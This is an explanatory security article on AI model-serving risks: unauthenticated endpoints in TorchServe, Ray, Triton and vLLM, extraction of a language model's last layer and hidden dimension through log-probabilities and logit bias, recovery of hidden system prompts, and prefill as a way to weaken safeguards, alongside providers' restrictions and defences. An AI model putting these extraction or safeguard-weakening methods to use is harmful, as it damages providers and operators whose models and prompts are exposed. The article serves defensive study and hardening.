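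TorchServe's developers later restricted access further. Under the defaults in PyTorch's *Security Policy*, callers need a token, a secret string that works like a key, and nobody can add or delete models after the server has started unless an administrator turns that function back on. This doesn't affect customers who only request answers. The developers have since stopped maintaining TorchServe, so anyone still using it keeps these good defaults but can't expect flaws to be fixed.

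Ray's case is more difficult because its dangerous endpoint works as its maintainers intended. Developers use it to submit jobs, and a job can be any program. The endpoint had no login by default because the maintainers designed it for a strictly controlled network. They dispute that this is a vulnerability, but *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that attackers were using the endpoint by late 2023 and that a new group was doing so in November 2025.

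The later attackers used other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency and searched them for cloud credentials. They limited the mining to about 60% of the processors so that owners would be less likely to notice. They could also read the error messages from their failed attempts in Ray's job history, which helped them correct the next ones. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo Security counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in their earlier research. They confirmed that attackers had taken over some of these servers, but others were honeypots, so 230,000 is not a count of victims.

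Ray can't remove the job endpoint because its users need a way to submit jobs. Version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added token authentication but left it off by default, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records as a separate vulnerability. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 extends that default to all clusters. Even in version 2.59, one standard way of starting a cluster only prints a warning if no token exists and carries on without a login.

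Nvidia's Triton Inference Server had a public endpoint for sharing memory. A program on the same machine can place a large input in a region of memory and have Triton read it there, which is faster than sending it over a network. Remote customers have no such region to share, so they have no use for the endpoint. But Triton let remote callers use it without logging in, and it didn't check whether the region they named was theirs or one of Triton's own.

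*Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (2025), from the cloud security company Wiz, explains how an attacker could combine this with an error message that disclosed the name of a private memory region. The attacker could then access Triton's internal memory and potentially control the whole server. Wiz demonstrated the weakness but did not report any real attacks. Nvidia fixed it in version 25.07, released in August 2025, about 11 weeks after Wiz reported the problem.

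Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* describes another shared-memory flaw, disclosed that September after the first had been repaired, which let an attacker corrupt memory in versions before 25.08. An operator who had blocked the sharing endpoint from the internet would have been protected from the first attack even before it was discovered. The second may have used a different route, so the same block might not have stopped it.

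### Whether a login is enough

Requiring a valid key at every endpoint would let administrators work from anywhere while keeping strangers out, though it may not remove the need to close some endpoints. A working login would have stopped strangers from using TorchServe's management port or submitting jobs to Ray. A server can also issue different keys for different purposes. TorchServe creates one for management and another for inference, as PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* describes, so a customer's key doesn't allow its holder to replace the model.

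However, attackers can obtain keys. Those who took over Ray clusters looked for credentials there, and developers sometimes leave keys in code that they later share. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* advises against that practice and describes keys as basic protection rather than a comprehensive security solution. A thief with a management key can do whatever the key allows, but can't load a model if model loading is turned off, as it now is by default in TorchServe.

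A login also can't protect the code that runs before it. A server has to accept the connection and read at least part of the request before it can check the key, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that code doesn't need an account. Closing the port to the public prevents direct attacks from outside the network, although an attacker may still get in through another machine on the same network.

The check may also not cover a given endpoint. According to an earlier version of vLLM's documentation, the key protected only addresses beginning with /v1. The current version adds /v2 and /inference, but some endpoints that can pause the service or update the model's weights remain unprotected. The documentation also lists one address both as protected and as a way to bypass the key, so an operator would do better to test each address without a key than to rely on the list.

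The key can also give customers too much access. vLLM has an optional function for loading adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The key that customers use to get answers also gives them access to this function. The developers leave the function off by default and advise operators who turn it on to restrict it to trusted administrators by means other than the key.

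Under Ray's guidance, operators should use token authentication in addition to a controlled network, not instead of one. That seems right for management and debugging endpoints, where the public loses nothing if the operator closes them. Administrators lose some convenience, since they may have to connect through a private network first. The operator can't close an inference endpoint without closing the service, so there they have to rely mostly on authentication and limits on use.

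### What vLLM's developers advise closing

In the documentation, vLLM's developers currently advise operators to block every incoming connection except those to the port that serves requests. This matters even on a single machine, because a PyTorch component that vLLM uses to coordinate its processes may accept connections from anywhere without a login. A second, optional interface, which uses the gRPC protocol, has no authentication or encryption either. It is off by default, and the developers advise keeping it away from untrusted clients.

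They also tell operators never to enable the debugging endpoints in production, since one of them lets the caller run arbitrary functions inside the engine. Another optional endpoint reveals the template that arranges instructions and messages for the model, and they advise enabling it only if someone needs that information.

For the remaining endpoints, the developers recommend a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives all outside requests and decides which to forward. It should forward only requests for endpoints on an allowlist of those customers need. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, which covers another model server, also recommends a reverse proxy, for encryption and user authorisation. It suggests accepting only local connections when nobody needs remote access.

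A support chatbot might need only one address on the allowlist, the one that returns chat replies. The operator's monitoring software can call the health endpoint from inside the network. An allowlist is safer here than a list of forbidden addresses, because an update to the server may add endpoints that the operator doesn't know about. However, a customer who needs a new endpoint will get an error until someone adds it to the list. The proxy must also be the only route to the server, since a caller who can connect directly will bypass the allowlist.

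## Scores and log-probabilities in the output

The endpoint that returns answers has to stay open, but the operator can follow the NCSC's advice and limit each answer to what users need. How much withholding scores and log-probabilities protects the model depends on how easily an attacker can work them out from the rest of the output.

### From a label to a full set of logits

Suppose a model sorts customers' messages into refund requests, complaints and everything else. Its operator could return any of the first three outputs in the table. The last two apply to language models, which choose among tokens instead of a few categories.

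| Output | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Label | refund | Which category won |
| Rounded score | refund, 0.7 | Roughly how sure the model was |
| Full scores | refund 0.7032, complaint 0.2410, other 0.0558 | The balance between all the categories |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The 5 likeliest next tokens, each with its log-probability | The likeliest few of many thousands of options |
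| All logits | One number for every token in the vocabulary | Everything the model's last layer produced |

A logit is the raw score that a model gives each option before it converts the scores to probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, option *i* has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A complete list of log-probabilities therefore reveals every logit apart from that shared amount, and a provider gains almost nothing by returning the complete list instead of the logits. A top-5 list looks much safer, since it leaves out nearly the whole vocabulary.

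### What happened when classifiers returned only labels

Research on classifiers from before the era of chatbots suggests that withholding scores makes attacks more expensive but seldom prevents them. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers of prediction services could copy simple models by using the scores. Take a model with 20 inputs that computes its score as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b a constant. Rearranging gives

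ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker chooses x and sees p, so each reply gives a linear equation in 21 unknowns, and 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

Rounding the score makes these equations approximate, but the same method still works. From a reply of 0.73, the attacker can work out that w·x + b is between about 0.97 and 1.02, so a good copy takes more queries. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can look for inputs where the label flips. They start with one input on each side and halve the gap 20 times, which locates such a point to about one part in a million. Twenty suitable points determine the boundary between the two labels, so the attack takes about 400 queries instead of 21. The copy then gives the same labels as the original, although the attacker never learns how confident the original was. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still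 extract models from services that left out the scores.

Evasion attacks developed in a similar way. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) states that attackers who can only query an image classifier can make it report an object of their choice nearly 100% of the time with a few thousand queries. In 2018 Brendel and colleagues published an attack that needed only the final label, and a later attack, HopSkipJump, did the same with fewer queries.

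Membership inference attacks originally relied on models being more confident about records from their training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) used only the predicted labels, making many slightly altered copies of a record and checking how consistently the model labelled them. This worked about as well as the attacks that used scores, but it took many queries for each record.

### How log-probabilities exposed a model's last layer

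Language models were harder to copy than the networks earlier researchers had reconstructed. They are vastly larger, and they take tokens instead of continuous numbers, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started with the model's last layer instead of the first.

A language model first turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits, W·g(p). The hidden dimension, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The logits can therefore vary in only h independent ways, however many prompts an attacker sends.

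A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and h = 2 shows why this reveals h. Its last layer turns two hidden numbers (a, b) into the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). One prompt produces the hidden numbers (1, 0), which give the logits (1, 0, 1, 2). A second produces (0, 1), which gives (0, 1, 1, −1), and a third produces (3, 2), which gives (3, 2, 5, 4). An attacker who sees only the logits can check that the third set is three times the first plus twice the second. Every further set will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker concludes that h is 2. In general, a matrix whose rows are sets of logits has rank at most h, and its rank normally reaches h after h varied prompts.

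Real logits contain small rounding errors, so no set is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each independent direction contributed and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they could see the drop with slightly more than 2,048 sets of logits. Their estimate of the hidden dimension was off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

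An attacker can use the same table of logits to recover the last layer, W, but only as W·G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. The attacker can't determine G because multiplying W by any such matrix and adjusting the rest of the model to compensate would leave every output unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and also let customers set a logit bias, which raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens. Neither feature looks dangerous alone, but a customer could use the bias to lift any token into the top five and so obtain log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, a few tokens at a time. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

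| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions. The researchers extracted the complete last layer only from ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, and then deleted the data. They did not extract it from the newer models because they wanted to protect the weights, so the costs for those models are estimates.

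Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer, not a working model. In the LLaMA version mentioned above, that layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. Their result matters mainly because it disproved the assumption that outsiders could learn nothing exact about a commercial language model's weights.

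OpenAI asked one research team not to publish the hidden dimension of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and used it on another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. Their measurements pointed to a hidden dimension between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty readings can only push the estimate up. From that they inferred that the model has around 7 billion active parameters, though this inference is much less certain.

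### OpenAI's successive restrictions

OpenAI has narrowed these features several times since 2023, so its changes are a good test of whether attackers find substitute routes. Customers could once combine two settings, echo and logprobs, to get the log-probability of every token in a text they sent. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI blocked this combination around September 2023 but left each setting available on its own.

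The combination had been a cheap way to measure how likely a model was to produce a particular text. Hayase and colleagues needed that likelihood to search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and they reconstructed it at a higher cost from features that were still open. OpenAI soon made one of those features more widely available. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it added log-probabilities for generated tokens to Chat Completions, its programming interface for chat models, on 15 December 2023.

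The second restriction came in March 2024, after Carlini and colleagues had privately reported their attack to OpenAI and Google. Logit bias still influenced which token the model chose, but it no longer affected the list of top log-probabilities, so an attacker could no longer use it to make an unlikely token appear there.

OpenAI's changelog has no entry for this change, and some customers found out when their software stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer dates the change to 3 March. This customer had been using the bias to restrict the list to a few tokens of interest, as one might to compare the probabilities of answers A to E in a multiple-choice test. A participant in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that the service now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of 5. That would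 have made up for some of the loss if the tokens of interest were among the top 20.

OpenAI had kept both features and withheld only their interaction. Customers who used just one of them lost nothing, and the bias could still steer the model's choice of token. But an attacker can adjust the bias on a token until the model just begins to choose it, and so learn how far that token's score was below the top one. This binary search still worked in May 2024, according to Hayase and colleagues, though it made their attack significantly more expensive.

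Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries attacks of this kind need with and without log-probabilities. With top-5 log-probabilities and logit bias together, their best attack took a quarter of a query per logit. With logit bias alone, the best took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many, and was slightly less precise. Elsewhere in the paper they give the ratio as 10. A simpler search that treats each token separately took 10 queries per logit.

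Closing the cheap route might raise the cost of finding the hidden dimension from $200 to a few thousand dollars. That would deter a curious student but hardly a rival company. The larger number of calls may protect the provider more than the higher price does, because it gives the provider more time to notice the attack.

### Counting the calls

Finlayson and colleagues give formulas for how expensive the search is. Let v be the size of the vocabulary, β the range of bias to search and ε the precision the attacker wants. Each step of a binary search halves the remaining range, so a token takes log(β/ε) steps, with logarithms to base 2. A full set of log-probabilities for one prompt then takes

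v · log(β/ε) calls.

If v is 100,000 and the attacker searches a range of 200 to the nearest 0.01, then β/ε is 20,000. Its base-2 logarithm is about 14.3, so one prompt takes roughly 1.4 million calls.

An attacker who already knows the model's pattern of possible outputs can do much better. Outputs vary in only d independent ways, where d is what Carlini and colleagues call h. After measuring d suitable tokens, the attacker can calculate the rest. The cost falls to

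d · log(β/ε) calls,

which for d = 4,096 is about 59,000, or 24 times fewer.

The attacker has to learn that pattern first, which requires a full set of log-probabilities for each of 4,096 prompts. At 1.4 million calls per prompt, that is about 5.9 billion calls. If the provider allowed 500 calls a minute per account (an invented limit), a single account would need 22 years to learn the pattern, then about two hours for each new prompt. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker who finished this first step could publish the pattern for others to reuse. A pattern collected earlier, while a method that took fewer calls was available, would also stay useful until the provider changed the model's last layer.

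Their cost estimates use a finer precision, with β/ε at 100 million. They estimate that one full output takes 800,000 calls without log-probabilities and 25,000 with them, and that the whole preparation costs $16,384 and $512 respectively. However, the 800,000 figure corresponds to a base-10 logarithm. A search by halving needs base 2, which gives about 2.7 million calls. The best method that Carlini and colleagues tested would need only about 370,000 for a vocabulary of this size, because it adjusts many tokens at once. The formula describes only one method of attack, so an attacker may be able to spend less than its result suggests.

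### Removing or replacing logit bias

Finlayson and colleagues thought that withholding log-probabilities was not enough, because the search needs only the model's choice. They thought removing logit bias would work, because nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. But Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as unrestricted control over temperature, which determines how random the model's choices are, might leak the same information.

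Removing logit bias would take a useful control away from customers. Some use it to block unwanted words or to keep a reply within a fixed set of options. Researchers have also used it to imitate the effects of further training without changing the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a blocklist of tokens, chosen by the customer, that the model must not produce. An attacker could repeatedly block the highest-scoring token to learn the order of the rest, but would not learn the gaps between their scores, which the attack requires. Customers could still block unwanted words, but they would lose finer adjustments, such as making a word slightly less common.

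They also examined several defences that leave the feature in place:

- The provider could add noise to the logits. Enough of it would stop the attack, but it would also make the figures less useful to everyone else.
- A limit on biased queries per prompt would keep an attacker from collecting enough logits. The provider would have to remember every customer's queries, and pool them to catch people with several accounts, which creates a privacy problem of its own.
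- Software could look for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have defeated many such detectors.
- The provider could pad the last layer with extra dimensions that hardly affect the answers, so that the model looks wider than it is. This conceals h without repairing anything else.
- A different design of the last layer would remove the weakness. For a new model that means a larger and slower final step, and an existing model would need retraining.

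Of these measures, the blocklist seems the best choice for most providers because it is easy to enforce and still works when attackers know about it. Finlayson and colleagues recommended no change. They argued that a rival can't build a better model from knowing the hidden dimension, that people could already train imitations on a model's outputs, and that customers benefit from being able to check what they are buying. The first two points are persuasive for the attacks known in 2024, but less reassuring about later attacks that might build on the stolen layer.

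### Recovering hidden prompts

Log-probabilities also carry information about the prompt, including any part that the operator hides from users. A company that builds a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and may consider it confidential. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the log-probabilities of the reply, a method they call PILS.

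An earlier method used the log-probabilities for only the first token of the reply, because the full set for each token is so large. Outputs can vary in only a limited number of ways, so PILS needs only about as many values per token as the model has hidden dimensions. This makes it practical to use many tokens of the reply. Later tokens help because a model often returns to different parts of the prompt as it writes.

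The table compares PILS with a method that uses only the text of replies. Both targeted Llama 2 Chat, an open model from 2023. The first three rows give the share of prompts each method recovered word for word. The last two give a score out of 100 for how many tokens the guess and the real prompt had in common.

| Hidden prompt | Text only | Log-probabilities (PILS) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 21.1% | 51.1% |
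| Requests for computer code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| General requests to an assistant | 1.2% | 13.0% |
| System prompts from a public collection | 25.3 | 38.3 |
| System prompts of customised chatbots | 32.2 | 34.1 |

Log-probabilities made a great difference for ordinary requests but a much smaller one for system prompts, which operators are most likely to want to hide. For customised chatbots, the difference between the two scores is within the margin of error. Withholding log-probabilities would do little to protect this kind of system prompt, because the text of the replies already reveals about as much. PILS was also less successful with the newer Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 32.6% of instructions and 21.6% of code requests.

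These experiments used open models, which give direct access to log-probabilities. Nazir and colleagues describe the method as compatible with OpenAI's service, where an attacker could find each value by adjusting the logit bias. They assume about 4,600 values per token for gpt-3.5-turbo, so recovering the values for a 32-token reply, at 14 calls per value, would take about 2 million calls.

Training the second model is a bigger obstacle. It took 2 million prompts, with 16 tokens of reply for each, which on gpt-3.5-turbo would mean collecting about 147 billion values. An attacker might instead train it on an open model and apply it to a closed one. In a test of this kind of transfer, from Llama 2 to an open Mistral model, PILS scored 37.7 on the instructions, considerably worse than the text-only method's 61.0.

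The risk is greatest for a company that runs a published model and returns detailed log-probabilities, because an attacker can train on their own copy of the model. Such a company could remove logit bias, which Nazir and colleagues agree would block their attack, or return fewer values. Keeping passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt would also be wise.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft offer now

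OpenAI's newest models give customers less access to log-probabilities than the models that researchers attacked in 2024. Most of the new models reason before they answer, and they return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Two of the models, including the most capable, don't let customers turn reasoning off, so they don't return log-probabilities at all.

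| Service and models | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not on the guide's list of settings to remove |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Not on the guide's list of settings to remove |
| Microsoft Azure: reasoning models, August 2025 | No | No |

The entries for logit bias in the first two rows are no guarantee that it works. OpenAI warns in its API reference page, *Create chat completion*, that support for settings can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models in 2025.

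OpenAI's guide doesn't present the change as a security measure. The change also applies to temperature and another sampling control, so the company may have found these settings a poor fit for models that write long hidden reasoning before each answer. Either way, an attacker who can't see log-probabilities can't use the easier method, and one who also can't bias the output can't recover them by search.

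Some customers who depend on log-probabilities can stay with older models, but OpenAI is retiring many of them. It plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the models that Carlini and colleagues tested, on 28 September 2026, and gpt-4 and the remaining versions of gpt-3.5-turbo on 23 October 2026. Older models also don't help customers who need log-probabilities from the most capable model.

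### What customers and auditors lose

Customers can use log-probabilities to decide when to distrust an answer. A company that uses a language model to sort insurance claims might send a claim to a person whenever the model gives its answer a probability below 90%. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 90% are correct. Customers need the probabilities to check calibration on past claims.

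A customer who can't see log-probabilities can still estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the true probability is 80%, an estimate from a hundred repetitions will usually be within about four percentage points of it. That is accurate enough for sorting claims, but it costs a hundred times as much as one answer with its log-probability.

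Withholding log-probabilities hinders an attacker who wants the last layer more than a customer who cares only about the most likely answers, because the attack needs precise values for thousands of tokens, most of which the model would almost never choose. But it also badly hinders a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous reply. The researcher can find this out in a single call with log-probabilities, but would need millions of calls to estimate it by counting how often the reply appears.

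Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that closed-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, because auditors who can see inside a model can run stronger tests and explain what they find. They argued for giving auditors more access than the public gets. If a provider also removes scores or log-probabilities from the public output, auditors without special access have even less to work with.

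Auditors may want to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model or replaced it with a cheaper one. Full outputs are well suited to this, because Finlayson and colleagues showed that a model's pattern of possible outputs works as a signature. They compared an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model with the patterns of several models. The output matched only the checkpoint it came from, and not the ones immediately before and after it.

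If the log-probabilities change but the signature stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model without changing the last layer. A new signature suggests that the provider retrained the whole model. The signature could also expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence. But a company that expected this test could retrain the model slightly to change the signature, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model is original.

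Auditors don't always need the full pattern. They could send the same short prompt every day and record the top 20 log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service returned slightly different values for identical requests, perhaps because different machines had handled them, so a single comparison could mislead auditors. Averaging many replies would help separate this noise from a real change.

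Auditors who see only text have a harder task, because two similar models will often write the same reply. In 2025, Cai and colleagues compared ways of detecting substituted models and found that tests based on text alone were unreliable against subtle changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many providers did not offer them.

A provider could reserve log-probabilities for researchers it has vetted. This would support studies of calibration or rare behaviour while keeping the figures from anonymous attackers. It wouldn't help auditors detect model substitution, since a dishonest provider could give the vetted researchers the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. Those auditors have to use the same service as ordinary customers, preferably without the provider recognising them, so attackers can also get any output the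 auditors rely on. A provider that wants to allow such checks could return a short list of log-probabilities to everyone and withhold logit bias. This would let auditors compare the figures from day to day without giving attackers a known way to recover log-probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary.

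## Controls that let users steer or retrain the model

Logit bias is one of several controls that let customers influence a model's answer. Depending on the provider, customers may also be able to write the answer's opening words, edit earlier parts of the conversation, set how random the answer is, or make the model use a particular tool. Some providers let customers retrain the model on their own examples. Developers have good uses for all of these controls, but each one also lets an outsider make a decision that the model or its provider would otherwise make.

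Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted several of these controls during 2026. It cited security only for the restrictions on conversation history and the reasoning stored in it. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| What customers can no longer do | First model affected | Reason Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill an answer | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | Newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need it |
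| Change the sampling settings | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | None in the release notes |
| Force the model to use a tool | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | It skips the model's reasoning and lowers quality |
| Edit the conversation that came before a block of reasoning | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September (new accounts) | Security: to hinder distillation |
| Reuse reasoning from an unrelated account | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 September | Privacy, and to hinder distillation |

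### Prefill

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. With prefill, the customer supplies the first words of the answer and the model continues as if it had written them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for earlier models, recommended this. For example, if the customer starts the answer with an opening curly bracket, the model skips any introduction and writes JSON, a format that programs can read. Starting with a character's name helps the model stay in that role.

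Prefill lets a user write the opening words of the model's answer, whereas the model may decline an ordinary prompt that asks for a certain opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in 2024 that prefill could weaken a model's safeguards, because safety training at the time mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer.

Requests that use prefill with Claude 4.6 or later models return an error. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the models have improved enough that most uses no longer require prefill. Anthropic's explanation does not mention security. The change did not affect customers who had turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, because Anthropic had never supported prefill in that mode.

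Anthropic suggests a replacement for each common use:

| Use of prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Produce a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, which restrict the answer to a format the customer defines |
| Choose from a fixed set of labels | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only those labels |
| Skip introductory remarks | An instruction, with software to remove any that remain |
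| Avoid unnecessary refusals | A clearer prompt |
| Continue an interrupted answer | A message that quotes the end of the answer and asks the model to go on |
| Repeat reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages or through tools |

Structured outputs are probably better than prefill for producing JSON, because prefilling an opening bracket doesn't guarantee that the rest will be valid. Quoting an interrupted answer back to the model works less well than prefill for continuing it, because the model may repeat itself or change direction instead of carrying on from where it stopped. Without prefill, researchers also lose an easy way to test whether a model recovers after a bad start to its own answer.

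The switch caused some trouble for software built on Claude. Agno, which makes tools for building AI agents, found that conversations ending with one of the model's own messages could fail silently or produce malformed requests. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (Agno, 2026) describes an April fix that adds a user message to the end of such conversations.

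Attackers still have some alternatives. Older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 still accept prefill, at least until Anthropic retires them. On newer models, a customer can still insert made-up Claude answers earlier in the conversation. These may influence the next answer, but the model writes the opening words of that answer itself.

### Sampling settings

Sampling settings control how a service picks each token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature. The service divides every logit by the temperature before converting the logits to probabilities. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the most likely token rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. Developers tend to choose a low temperature for sorting insurance claims, where they want consistent results, and a higher one for suggesting product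 names. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

A high temperature makes rare outputs easier for an outsider to observe. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. With a gap of 10, the likelier token appears about 22,000 times as often as the other at a temperature of 1, but only about 148 times as often at a temperature of 2. Someone who can't see log-probabilities could therefore estimate large gaps by counting answers, using far fewer queries at the higher temperature. A safety researcher looking for rare behaviour benefits in the same way. Capping the temperature at 1 removes this shortcut and doesn't affect most ordinary uses.

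For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told customers to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Several models from Opus 4.7 onwards, including Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Sonnet 5 in June, have rejected any value other than the default for temperature, top-p or top-k. The release notes give no reason for this. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) do explain an earlier, milder change, which lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors with tools. Customers could reverse that change.

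Anthropic noted in November 2026 that text Sonnet 4.6 writes with non-default settings may also lack one safeguard, the statistical watermark that identifies it as Claude's. It does not present this as a reason for the restrictions.

Customers can use the prompt to ask for variety or consistency, but an instruction is less precise than a numerical temperature setting. Removing that setting also caused errors for at least one large software company, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the new model failed when reached through Amazon's cloud. Cursor's staff replied that their software was still sending a temperature. Another user's team had already switched to Anthropic's own coding tool to try the model.

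### Forced tool use

A model that can call tools, such as a weather lookup, normally decides whether to call one. Forced tool use is a setting that makes the model call a tool, either a particular one or any of those available. Developers often use it to get data in a fixed form, by defining a tool called something like "record summary" and requiring the model to fill in its fields.

Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, reject requests that force them to call a tool. Both models always reason before answering, and a forced call would skip that step. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the model would then write its reasoning into the fields of the tool call, making their contents worse. A forced call could therefore expose some reasoning that the service normally hides, but Anthropic discusses only the effect on quality. The same restriction applies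 to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

Customers can name the tool in the prompt and turn on a strict mode, which ensures that any call matches the required format. They lose the guarantee that the model will call the tool, although Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 reliably follows explicit instructions to use one. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use strict mode on Fable models and have to rely on the instruction alone.

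A developer may run into the restriction without choosing Anthropic's setting. LiteLLM, a program that lets developers use many companies' models through one interface, translates OpenAI's option for requiring a tool into Anthropic's equivalent. According to LiteLLM, requests using this option that worked on Fable 5 therefore fail on Fable 5.1 if left unchanged.

### Editing the conversation

Software that uses Anthropic's API normally sends the whole conversation with each new message, including the system prompt, the list of tools and Claude's earlier answers. A developer can therefore change any of it between messages, for instance by replacing fifty old messages with a summary. An outsider can do the same, and can insert answers that Claude never gave.

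The returned material also includes what Anthropic calls thinking blocks, which record the reasoning behind each answer. Anthropic encrypts them, so customers hold them but can't read them. Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking* that editing the conversation before a block could lead Claude to reveal the reasoning inside it, and that this technique is common in large distillation campaigns. In its technical guide, Anthropic also gives a broader reason, to prevent anyone from replaying reasoning under different and possibly hostile instructions.

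The new check relies on a signature in each thinking block. When the block comes back, the service checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before it match those that produced it. If a travel company's software updates the time in its system prompt before every message, the check fails on the second message because the prompt no longer matches. Changing the maximum answer length doesn't affect the check, since that setting isn't part of the conversation. For linked images, the check covers the file's contents, so it fails if the same link now leads to a newer screenshot but passes if a new link leads to the same file.

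A request that fails the check gets an error. The customer can instead ask the service to discard the affected reasoning and continue, but the model may then have to repeat work, which can greatly increase the number of tokens it writes. Anthropic recommends this option only as a temporary measure.

Most of the legitimate edits have replacements:

- Customers can add new system instructions partway through a conversation without touching the original ones, and can limit a reminder to a single turn.
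- They can offer or withdraw tools by adding a message, for example when a user logs in.
- Anthropic's servers can summarise old messages or clear out old tool results, and the check does not count this as an edit.
- Customers who prefer to write their own summaries can start again from the summary, without the old reasoning. Anthropic says that this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most work.

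A developer can no longer remove a message from the middle of a conversation and keep the reasoning that follows it. Several replacements were also still in beta when the check began, so developers had to rebuild working software around features that might change.

On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, the check applies to every account. Mythos 5.1 does not run the check, but it is available only to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for defensive security work.

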